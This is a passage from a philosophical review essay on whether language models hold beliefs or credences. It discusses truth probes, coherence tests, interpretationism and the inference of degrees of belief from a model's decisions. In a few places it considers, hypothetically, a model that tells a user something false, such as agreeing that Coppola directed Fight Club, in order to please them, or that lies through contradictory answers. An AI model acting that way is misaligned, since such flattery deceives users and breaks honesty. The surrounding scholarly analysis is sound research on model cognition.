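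Even if such training works, it may not change what the probabilities over a user's message mean. Raters judge the model's answers, and assistant training usually leaves the user's words out of the loss. A state that forms while the network reads "Sofia Coppola" can affect the answer, so it could acquire truth as its standard. The probability of "Sofia" doesn't affect the answer, so this training gives no reason to call a high probability defective when the claim is false.

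The argument poses a problem for inferring beliefs from supplied text. Li, Shi and colleagues found that base models predict human writing better than their tuned versions, but Hofweber and colleagues argue that base models are the weaker candidates for belief. On that view, the model that best predicts a user's words would have no beliefs for those predictions to reveal. Tuned models might have beliefs, but they predict the words less well, and Srey and colleagues' most informative score was also worse at separating true claims from false ones in tuned models.

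Levinstein and Herrmann avoid part of this problem by allowing that a base model may have beliefs. But a perfect predictor of text would still give "green" a probability of 0.61, even if it correctly represented that most bananas are yellow.

### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like. They look inside the network because the usual ways of measuring human beliefs don't carry over to language models. An economist can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Researchers can, however, read and change every number inside an open-weight model.

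The table's last column applies their conditions to the probability of a claim in a user's message, using results from Srey and colleagues for accuracy and from Kauf and colleagues for coherence.

| Condition | What it requires | Probability of a supplied claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mostly correct where the model should have true beliefs | AUC of 0.73 in English, 0.55 in Hindi |
| Coherence | Obeys logic and the probability axioms, and survives rewording | Correlation of 0.27–0.56 between paraphrases |
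| Uniformity | One method of reading it works across subjects | Depends on the likely author and the context |
| Use | Helps determine what the model outputs | Normally has no effect on the output |

All four conditions can be met to varying degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein intended them for states inside the network. The probability a model assigns to a claim it was given could fail to meet the conditions even if an internal state that helped produce that probability met them.

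#### Accuracy and its limits

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. But accuracy on a test set can be misleading. Following a method by Azaria and Mitchell, Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on the internal activity of LLaMA 30B, an early open-weight model, using labelled true and false statements about subjects such as animals and cities. On scientific facts, the last-layer probe was right 82.6% of the time.

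Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the probes on negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 40.8%, worse than the roughly 50% expected from guessing. It was still only 52.6% after they added the original scientific facts and some negated statements about companies to the training set. The probes had apparently detected something other than truth that correlated with it in simple sentences.

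Another method, by Burns and colleagues, uses no labels. It trains a probe to give a statement and its negation scores that are far apart and add up to about 1. Levinstein and Herrmann's version was between 50% and 57% accurate. In the last layer, the average score was 0.968 for statements without a negation and 0.035 for negated ones, whether or not they were true, because the probe had learned to detect the word "not".

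Better training might fix that particular fault, but coherence can't single out truth. Let $C$ be the claim that most people believe $x$. For any coherent probabilities,

$$P(x \wedge C) + P(\neg(x \wedge C)) = 1$$

A probe for "true and commonly believed" could therefore pass the same test as a probe for "true". Labelled data has a similar weakness, because researchers can label only settled facts, most of which are also commonly believed.

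A probe's output may be accurate and still not be the model's credence. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. If the forecaster reverses the uncle's tips, the forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not what he believes. To learn his beliefs, we would have to look at the predictions he uses when he buys shares.

#### Why coherence matters

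If a person's credence in a claim is 0.11, their credence in its negation should be 0.89. If it is 0.42 instead, they would regard 0.11 and 0.42 as fair prices for two tickets, one paying 1 if the claim is true and the other paying 1 if it is false. Anyone could buy both tickets from them for 0.53 and collect 1 whatever happened. De Finetti proved that a set of credences avoids such guaranteed losses only if it fits some probability distribution. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) applies this coherence theorem to the probabilities that models state, which can be done without knowing which events occurred.

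Hofweber and colleagues rely instead on an argument about accuracy. The Brier score adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so a lower score is better. James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones score better whatever the facts are. In this example, raising both credences by 0.235 makes them coherent.

| Credences in the claim and its negation | Brier score if the claim is true | Brier score if it is false |
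|---|---|---|
| 0.11 and 0.42 | 0.969 | 0.349 |
| 0.345 and 0.655 | 0.858 | 0.238 |

The argument applies only to a system that aims at accuracy. Hofweber and colleagues therefore don't fault a base model for being incoherent. If its training text contradicts itself, the model might have credences above 0.5 in both a claim and its negation. Tuned models are harder to judge, because their incoherence could be a failure of rationality or an accurate reflection of the text they learned from.

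Hofweber and colleagues suggest separating these explanations by training models on text whose coherence researchers control. They summarise such an experiment by Hase and colleagues (2024), in which a model's probabilities tracked the degree of incoherence in its training data. They think this largely supports the idea that rational norms are effective in models. But a system that only predicted text would do the same, so the result doesn't favour belief over prediction. When Hase and colleagues edited what the model had learned, its probabilities fell far short of what Bayes' rule requires.

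#### Testing models for coherence

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested coherence on 160 questions with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. Most questions were about whether one sentence follows from another, and the rest were about medical research. For each label, they asked whether it was correct and, separately, whether it was not, which gave 480 pairs of answers. For Qwen3.8-27B, they measured both the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its first token and the probabilities it wrote out. They also tested Jev, a model that its developer, TypeSafe, trained to return probabilities instead of text.

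| Measure | Qwen, first token | Qwen, written out | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the pair's sum from 1 | 0.293 | 0.122 | 0.064 |
| Pairs with "no" to both questions | 196 | 10 | 1 |
| Pairs with "yes" to both questions | 4 | 47 | 31 |

The example of 0.11 and 0.42 comes from this experiment, where they were Qwen's average first-token probabilities for "the label is entailment" and "the label is not entailment". Qwen also gave too little probability to statements that the label was one of the other two, so the word "not" wasn't the main problem. The errors were about as large when Qwen was confident in its answer about the label as when it was unsure.

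For Qwen, the sum was too low by 0.264 on average when measured from first tokens, and too high by 0.054 when measured from written probabilities. Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence comes partly from the method of measurement. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that if a model reports incoherent confidences, either its beliefs break the axioms or the method of extracting them distorts them. The first-token method is close to the Yes-No approximation, so that approximation is a poor measure of credence here. Some models do much better. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to almost exactly 1.

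Other tests use more demanding rules. The law of total probability says, for example, that the chance of a late train must equal

$$P(\text{late}) = P(\text{late} \mid \text{snow})\,P(\text{snow}) + P(\text{late} \mid \text{no snow})\,P(\text{no snow})$$

*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on this law and found that their coherence varied about 4.5-fold. Persistent incoherence on a question was a sign that the model's answer was wrong. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) counted a pair as exactly coherent only if it satisfied four constraints at once to within one part in 100 million. At most 0.206% of the pairs it tested did so, for any model and subject. Herrmann and Levinstein ask only for approximate coherence, since people aren't exactly coherent either.

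These tests concern answers or internal estimates. The probabilities a model assigns to supplied text can't behave like credences even in principle. After the words "The director of *Fight Club* was", the continuations "David Fincher" and "not Sofia Coppola" both make true claims, and a well-informed person could have a credence of 0.99 in each. But only one of the continuations can come next, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. If "David Fincher" has a probability of 0.95, "not Sofia Coppola" can have at most 0.05.

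#### Uniformity

Uniformity requires that the same method of reading a belief works for cities, numbers and every other subject. Otherwise researchers could not use the method on subjects where they don't already know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein describe weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark (2023), who found that the direction in a network that separates true from false statements could differ between positive and negative statements about cities. A less uniform system might still track truth piecemeal, so this condition is partly about what is useful to researchers.

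*Revealed Rationality* suggests keeping a model in one role, such as a weather forecaster, when testing its coherence, because it isn't clear that its probabilities should agree across roles. This is difficult with text the model didn't write, because the relevant role is the writer's and the model has to infer it.

### A prediction that nobody acts on

A network can predict the next token after every token of a user's message. The software uses only the prediction at the last position to choose the first token of the reply, and normally discards the others or never finishes calculating them. The probability that a researcher calculates for "Sofia" in the message is therefore not needed to generate the reply.

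The network calculates a token's vector at each layer from the previous layer's vectors for that token and the tokens before it. It calculates the probability of "Sofia" from the last layer's vector for "was". Because no layer comes after that one, the network uses this vector only to make the prediction. If someone changed the 0.002 to 0.9 after the network had calculated it, the reply would stay the same.

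Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use requires that a representation help determine the model's output in the way a belief would. In one of their examples, a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. Researchers then shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation. Even without an experiment, we can tell that the probability of "Sofia" would fail this kind of test.

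People have countless beliefs that they never act on but would if the occasion arose. You probably believe that the Pacific Ocean is larger than Lake Geneva. This may never have affected a decision, but you would rely on it if someone asked you or offered you a bet. The network can't rely on the discarded prediction in this way. If the user later asks who directed the film, the network can use the stored results of its earlier layers, but not the probability of 0.002.

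Pretraining did use such predictions, because errors at every position changed the weights, but that doesn't give them a role in a later conversation. Some software also uses a model's predictions of text that the model did not write. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens, and the software uses the large model's probabilities to decide which ones to keep. Those probabilities affect which words appear in the reply, but that doesn't make them about the film.

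#### What a record of surprise adds

The earlier layers' results affect the reply, and they may contain some of the same information as the discarded prediction. Asvin G. and Lindsey found activity in Llama that tracked the surprisal of the latest token and influenced the entropy of the next prediction. After the network processes "Sofia", it may therefore contain a record that the word was unexpected, which later computations can use.

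Such a record comes closer than the probability does to meeting the condition of use, but it has the wrong content for a belief about the film. The record could arise because the claim is false, because the name is rare, or because the user seemed likely to write something else. At most, it would be a belief-like state about the conversation, with content such as "that word was unlikely here".

A stronger test would compare false claims with true ones whose words are equally surprising. If the record of surprise were the same for both but the model corrected only the false claims, the correction would have to depend on some other state. In the customer-service experiment by Xu and colleagues, the false order status sometimes changed the model's next action without consistently raising surprisal, which suggests that a claim's influence on the model can vary separately from its surprisal.

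### What evidence from inside the network would add

Keeling and Street conclude that it is at least plausible that language models have credences, or degrees of confidence, but that the evidence is inconclusive. They mean states of the same kind as human credences, though a computer could realise them differently from a brain. They think the most promising argument is an inference to the best explanation. Some models can navigate a simulated environment with commands such as "move left" and then describe its layout. Credences about the layout would explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language.

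Successful probes make it more plausible that a model has credences, but they don't prove it. If a probe can predict from a network's activity whether statements are true, the activity contains information about truth. Keeling and Street point out that a different attitude could explain this, such as desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth. Even a belief-like state might only mark claims as true or false, whereas a credence is a degree of confidence.

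Levinstein and Herrmann suggest a way to look for degrees of belief. A researcher could tell a model that an urn contains six yellow balls and four purple ones, then train and test a probe on statements such as "The ball drawn is purple". The correct probability is 0.4, which a state that only marked claims as true or false could not represent. Wagner and Abend's distinction between text and events also applies, since the probe could pick up how often people write "purple" in such stories instead of how likely the draw is. Varying the number of balls while keeping the wording the same would help separate the two.

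More recently, *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) tested language models for all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, and their behaviour changed reliably when their activity was pushed along the directions that probes had found. Probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. The results were particularly good for single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. These results are much better evidence of belief than a token probability, because they include a test of use. They support belief on accounts that require only that a state play the right role, but they would not persuade Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who doubt that the states are about the world.

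If a state met these conditions, researchers could use it to measure how much a belief contributes to a prediction of someone else's words. They could push the state for "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" towards false and see how the probability of "Sofia" changed in a film critic's review and in a list of common mistakes about films. If the model predicts that critics will be right, "Sofia" should become more likely in the review. The same push might make "Sofia" less likely in the list, because the model would no longer treat the claim that Sofia directed the film as a mistake.

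## Belief as whatever best predicts behaviour

Testing whether an internal state counts as a belief requires looking inside the network, but people attribute beliefs to each other without looking inside anyone's head. Suppose a model names David Fincher whenever someone asks who directed *Fight Club*, corrects users who name Sofia Coppola, and recommends the film to someone who wants to see more of Fincher's work. We could predict all of this by supposing that the model believes Fincher directed the film. According to interpretationism, a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it predicts and explains its behaviour well enough, whatever its internal states are like.

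### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett developed the best-known version of this idea. As Frankish (2024) explains in *What are large language models doing?*, Dennett distinguished three strategies, or stances, for predicting what a system will do. In the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. In the design stance, we assume that it will do what its makers, or evolution, designed it to do. In the intentional stance, we work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its needs, senses and history, and predict that it will act rationally on them. For example, a thirsty animal that can see a pool will probably walk towards it, unless it also believes that a predator is waiting there.

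Dennett counts a system as a believer if its behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy". The beliefs need not exist as separate items inside the system, but they don't depend only on the interpreter, because the patterns in the behaviour are real.

Under Dennett's principle of parsimony, we should adopt the intentional stance only if the other stances can't feasibly predict as much, and attribute beliefs no more detailed than the predictions need. We might treat a thermostat as wanting to keep something at a certain level, but not as having beliefs about rooms and boilers, because it can't tell them apart from other things.

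A belief predicts behaviour only in combination with desires. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, quote Robert Stalnaker's definition, which says that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if that belief and your others were true. A model that believes Fincher directed a film will name him as the director if it wants to be truthful, but it might name Coppola if it wants to please a user who has already named Coppola.

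### Interpreting language models

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give three criteria for a good explanation of behaviour: it should make accurate predictions, cover a wide range of circumstances and be easy to apply. Strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. Atomic physics would predict a friend's trip to a café more accurately than "she wants coffee" does, but nobody could do the calculation. The claim that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is easy to apply, but we can only tell when the apple wants to fall by seeing it fall.

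In one of their examples, a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks for a list of Lu's features. The model might reply that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. Explaining this reply through weights and training data would be far too complicated to be useful, but we can predict much the same answers by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history. Attributing a belief can help even when the model makes something up. If it claims without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If its answers about Lu kept contradicting each other, we could predict nothing from the belief, and interpretationists would stop attributing it.

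Lederman and Mahowald also argue from names that models invent, such as "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre in a story. On a standard theory, a new name refers to someone only if whoever introduces it intends it to. So either models have intentions, the theory needs revising, or the name refers to no one. Lederman and Mahowald take this as some evidence that models have intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who hold that models' outputs are meaningless, must say that the name refers to no one.

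Frankish applied the intentional stance to a version of ChatGPT from the GPT-3.5 era. It answered that the novelist Balzac had married in Berdychiv, Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome that day, where the bride was, and which town a reader should visit to see where Balzac married. Every answer fitted the belief that the wedding was in Berdychiv, although in another trial the model answered Paris. Frankish concludes that such models have many beliefs but only one basic desire, which is to play a "chat game" by giving cooperative responses. He sees no reason to think that they want to inform or advise anyone, because doing so would serve no need of theirs.

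Goldstein and Levinstein are less certain that models have beliefs and desires. They think that a model writing text has enough choices to count as acting, and that coding agents, which plan, test and revise their work over many steps, strengthen the case. But users set an agent's goals, each session may start with no memory of the last, and training may have produced competing tendencies instead of a unified set of desires.

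They consider instability potentially the most serious problem, since a small change to a prompt can change a model's behaviour. One possible reply is that each conversation produces a different agent with its own beliefs. Another is that all the answers serve a single goal, such as pleasing the user, in which case contradictory answers are evidence of lying rather than of a lack of beliefs.

### Dispositions and quasi-beliefs

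On a closely related view, a belief is a pattern of dispositions, much like a personality trait. Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* (2025) gives the example of someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. This person is disposed to say so, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted by the sight of them and to think less of a friend who buys a pair. Some of these dispositions involve conscious feelings, so whether a language model has beliefs in this sense depends partly on whether it is conscious. Schwitzgebel expects no agreement about whether language models are conscious.

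He therefore introduces "belief*", which requires only the behavioural part of the pattern. A model believes* a proposition if it meets conditions like these:

- It consistently affirms the proposition when someone asks about it.
- It often brings the proposition up when it is relevant to something else the model is writing.
- It rarely denies the proposition or claims not to know.
- It draws obvious conclusions from the proposition when they matter to what it is about to write.
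- These tendencies stay fairly stable unless the model receives evidence against the proposition.

In early 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that models probably met these conditions for "Paris is the capital of France" but not for cobalt's position in the periodic table, about which Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave inconsistent answers. Current models are much better at such questions, so they probably have more beliefs*.

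The quasi-beliefs that Chalmers attributes to conversation threads serve a similar purpose. They meet the interpretationist definition of belief, but a researcher can attribute them without taking a position on whether a model really believes anything. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) also includes subjective probability among the attitudes researchers should look for in AI systems, so we could speak of quasi-credences in the same way.

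### Whether a probability is behaviour

The words a model writes are behaviour on all these accounts. The probability of 0.002 that it assigns to "Sofia" in a user's message is at most a disposition. If the software had cut the message off after "The director of *Fight Club* was" and sampled the next token from the model's unaltered distribution, that token would have been "Sofia" about once in 500 attempts.

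This is a disposition to finish someone else's sentence, which people have too. If a friend who always mixes up directors starts to say who made *Fight Club*, you might expect "Sofia Coppola", even though you would name Fincher yourself. An interpreter would explain your guess mainly by your beliefs about your friend.

Dennett's principle of parsimony also counts against reading the 0.002 as a belief about the film. Developers trained the network to predict text, so the design stance already leads us to expect a low probability for "Sofia" if people rarely write it there. Frankish makes a related point about text that models generate. We could treat a model as playing a next-word prediction game, but we would then have to attribute to it very detailed beliefs about word sequences, which would be no better than taking the design stance.

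A belief about the film could still be a useful explanation if it predicted the model's probabilities across many authors and contexts better than the design stance did, but we can't establish that from a single probability.

| Account | The model's reply names Fincher | The model gives "Sofia" 0.002 in a user's message |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | Behaviour that the belief predicts | A disposition, relevant only if the belief helps to predict it |
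| Belief* | Directly meets one of the conditions | Meets none of them, since they concern what the model itself affirms and infers |
| Quasi-belief | As for interpretationism, but it may not be a real belief | As for interpretationism |
| Representationalism | Evidence of a state that guides the reply | A by-product that a belief may have helped cause |

Schwitzgebel relies on ordinary judgement to decide which dispositions belong to a belief. Curry, an interpretationist, argues that a dispositional account has no principled way to tell one belief from another without drawing on interpretationism or a theory of inner states. If Curry is right, we have to ask whether the disposition to write "Sofia" makes better sense as part of a belief about users before we add it to the model's belief about the film.

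Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state, so the 0.002 could at most be one of its effects. Interpretationists hold that having a belief consists in showing a certain pattern in what one does and would do, so the disposition to produce that number would be part of having the belief if it fitted the pattern.

Representationalists and interpretationists could also disagree about a base model that gives "green" a probability of 0.61 in the earlier banana example. A representationalist might find an internal state that represents most bananas as yellow and conclude that the model believes they are. An interpretationist would look at how the model continues different texts, perhaps with "green" in stories and "yellow" in answers to quiz questions. The hypothesis that the model believes most bananas are yellow predicts only the quiz answers, while the hypothesis that it continues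 texts the way people do predicts both.

### One degree of belief behind 16 responses

Researchers can test interpretationism. Smolin and Wilder quote a definition by Goldstein and Lederman (2025), on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. In their test, described earlier, they looked for a single degree of belief $z$ behind a model's responses to 16 prompts, of six types, about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three domains (kidney disease, Werewolf games and social science experiments).

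| Type of prompt | Number | Example for kidney disease |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 1 | Estimate the probability that the patient has the disease |
| Rating or range | 2 | Choose from "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| Plain decision | 1 | Recommend screening or not |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 10% |
| Bet | 4 | Gain 9 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
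| Decision with costs | 4 | Missing a case is 9 times as bad as screening a healthy patient |

The examples in the last three rows call for the same choice. Someone with a degree of belief $z$ expects to gain $9z - (1 - z)$ points from the bet, which is positive only if $z$ is above 10%. Smolin and Wilder used four versions of each type, with equivalent thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%. A model that acts on one degree of belief and follows the instructions should therefore make the same choice in all three types at each threshold.

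Smolin and Wilder describe yes-or-no decisions with the equation $\text{logit} \Pr(a = 1 \mid z) = \alpha + \beta \, \text{logit}(z)$, where $a = 1$ means, for example, recommending screening. The model is equally likely to choose either option when $\text{logit}(z) = -\alpha/\beta$, which gives its decision threshold. They required $\beta$ to be positive, so a higher degree of belief $z$ always makes screening more likely. A larger $\beta$ makes the choice change more sharply around the threshold. The table shows the chance of recommending screening when the threshold is 20%.

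| Degree of belief $z$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 2$ | $\beta = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They fitted the constants on about 80% of the cases. On the rest, they inferred $z$ from the answers to the three probability questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse.

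For the most capable models, the concordance (the share of comparisons in the right order) was 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in responses (the $R^2$). The choices of less capable models depended only weakly on $z$, as in the column for $\beta = 0.5$, while those of the strongest models came closer to a sharp threshold.

Adding a second hidden number, or allowing a more flexible relationship between $z$ and the responses, didn't noticeably improve the predictions. For the strongest models, the predictions also worked for types of prompt and domains that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the constants, with an $R^2$ of about 0.6 to 0.8. For weaker models, the predictions became significantly worse in these cases.

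Weaker models also responded differently to equivalent prompts. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the matching decision, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest model. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even weaker models can have degrees of belief, though not necessarily as probabilities.

#### Stated probabilities as measurements

For the best models, the single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of the $z$ inferred from all the other available responses. It predicted the behaviour of weak models much less well.

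This supports Wagner and Abend's advice to have models state probabilities, at least for capable models and questions of this kind. But a stated probability can be a good measure of $z$ even if $z$ is wrong. A model that consistently overestimated the risk of kidney disease would state probabilities that were too high and recommend too many tests, and $z$ would still predict both.

#### Beliefs that shift during reasoning

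A model's degree of belief can also change as it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each domain without stating a probability. They sampled five pieces of reasoning for each case, then asked for a probability five times after each. About half of the variation in each case's answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and gave the model all 16 prompts after each. Other responses after the same reasoning generally predicted a response better than responses after different reasoning did. The latter still usually had some predictive value, presumably because they came from the same model and concerned the same case. They conclude that it is sometimes useful to attribute a belief to a particular instance of a model and not only to the model as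 a whole.

The model received no new facts about the patient while it reasoned. Some of the change may reflect better use of the evidence it already had. But different random samples of reasoning led to different probabilities, so some of the change must be due to chance, as when a model guesses that an author is "Maxwell" and then treats the guess as information.

### The missing test of supplied text

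Smolin and Wilder didn't measure token probabilities, so their results don't show whether the probability of a claim in a user's message depends on the same degree of belief.

Researchers could test this with the same patients. They would infer $z_i$ for each patient $i$ from the 16 prompts, as before. In a separate conversation, they would score a user's message that contained the patient's profile $x_i$ and ended with either "This patient has kidney disease" or "This patient does not have kidney disease". The difference between the two log-probabilities is

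$$s_i = \log p(\text{has} \mid x_i) - \log p(\text{does not have} \mid x_i)$$

They could then fit a straight line:

$$s_i = \gamma + \delta \, \text{logit}(z_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

The two sentences are the same for every patient, so the constant $\gamma$ captures any general preference for one wording. The error $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever $z_i$ doesn't explain. If $\delta$ were positive and the line predicted $s_i$ well for new patients, the probabilities would contain information about the model's degree of belief.

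This alone wouldn't show that the belief affected the probabilities. People are more likely to write that a patient has kidney disease if the profile lists diabetes and high blood pressure, and a model could learn this without any view about the patient. The experiment would therefore need at least two controls:

- **Different authors.** The researchers could attribute the message to a doctor who has seen the test results, then to a relative who always expects good news. If the model is mainly predicting the author, $s_i$ should follow $z_i$ more closely for the doctor.
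- **Different models.** Two models will disagree about some patients. If $s_i$ reflects a model's own belief, it should follow that model's $z_i$ more closely than the other's.

Even a model that passed the second control might only be predicting that users will judge the evidence as it does. Scoring the user's message after different samples of the model's reasoning wouldn't settle this, because reading the reasoning might persuade the user.

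Seven of the nine models have public weights, so outside researchers could run the experiment on them. They couldn't run it on the two GPT-5.6 models through OpenAI's chat interface, because it doesn't return log-probabilities for the messages it receives.

### Whether interpretation is too cheap

Congdon's objection to quasi-beliefs is that too many things may have beliefs if predictable behaviour is enough for belief. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned people's statements into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about them, yet it doesn't seem to differ from a language model only in degree.

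Lederman and Mahowald reply that attributing beliefs to a system has to work better than the alternatives. Treating ELIZA as a lookup table predicts its behaviour, including its mistakes, more accurately than attributing beliefs to it does, so it has no beliefs even if it fools someone for an hour. They accept that simple creatures such as spiders and sardines may have beliefs, since interpretationism doesn't require a believer to be intelligent or conscious.

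Wilder adds in a blog post that a system has beliefs only if we can predict its behaviour from what a rational agent would believe and do in its position. A system without beliefs can also be perfectly predictable. Without the rationality requirement, we could explain any behaviour by inventing strange enough beliefs and desires.

These replies work better for a model's answers than for its probabilities over a user's words. A table of how often each word follows the few words before it could also give "Sofia" a probability of 0.002, and we can predict this without attributing beliefs about films to the table.

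### When several beliefs and desires fit

The same behaviour can fit many combinations of beliefs and desires. If a model agrees with a user that Coppola directed *Fight Club*, it might believe this and want to be truthful, or it might believe that Fincher directed it and want to please the user. If no one combination predicts the model's behaviour best, there may be no single degree of belief to infer.

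This problem is serious in Smolin and Wilder's equation if decisions are the only evidence. Suppose we replace $\text{logit}(z)$ with $2\,\text{logit}(z)$ for every case and halve every $\beta$. The predicted decisions stay the same, but a degree of belief of 0.8 becomes 0.94. We can infer from the decisions which cases the model considers more likely, but not how likely it considers each one. Smolin and Wilder fix the scale by assuming that the probability a model states equals $z$ on average, so their numbers depend on the accuracy of the model's own reports.

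Their prompts specify the payoffs or the threshold, which leaves less uncertainty about the model's desires. When one $z$ predicts choices across all these payoffs and thresholds, explanations that need a different belief for each prompt become less plausible. Varying the payoffs can also help separate belief from acceptance, which means treating a claim as true for practical purposes, as a lawyer might treat a client as innocent. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that acceptance changes with the practical stakes, while belief should depend on the evidence. They argue that current probes are too coarse to detect the difference and that researchers should study behaviour across many contexts.

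Some interpretations that seem to be rivals may not conflict. Frankish considers whether ChatGPT believes that Balzac married in Berdychiv or only that saying so is a good move in the chat game. He suspects that both interpretations predict the same responses, which would make them two descriptions of one pattern. A representationalist would still ask whether the model's internal state represents the wedding or the sentence about it.

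The probability of 0.002 for "Sofia" can be interpreted in more ways. The model might believe that Fincher directed the film and expect the user to know this. It might believe that Coppola did and expect the user to be mistaken, or it might have no belief about the film and predict only what people usually write. With a decision, researchers can change the payoffs and see whether the choice changes. Predicting a user's words has no payoffs for the model, so researchers can change only what it knows about the film and the user.
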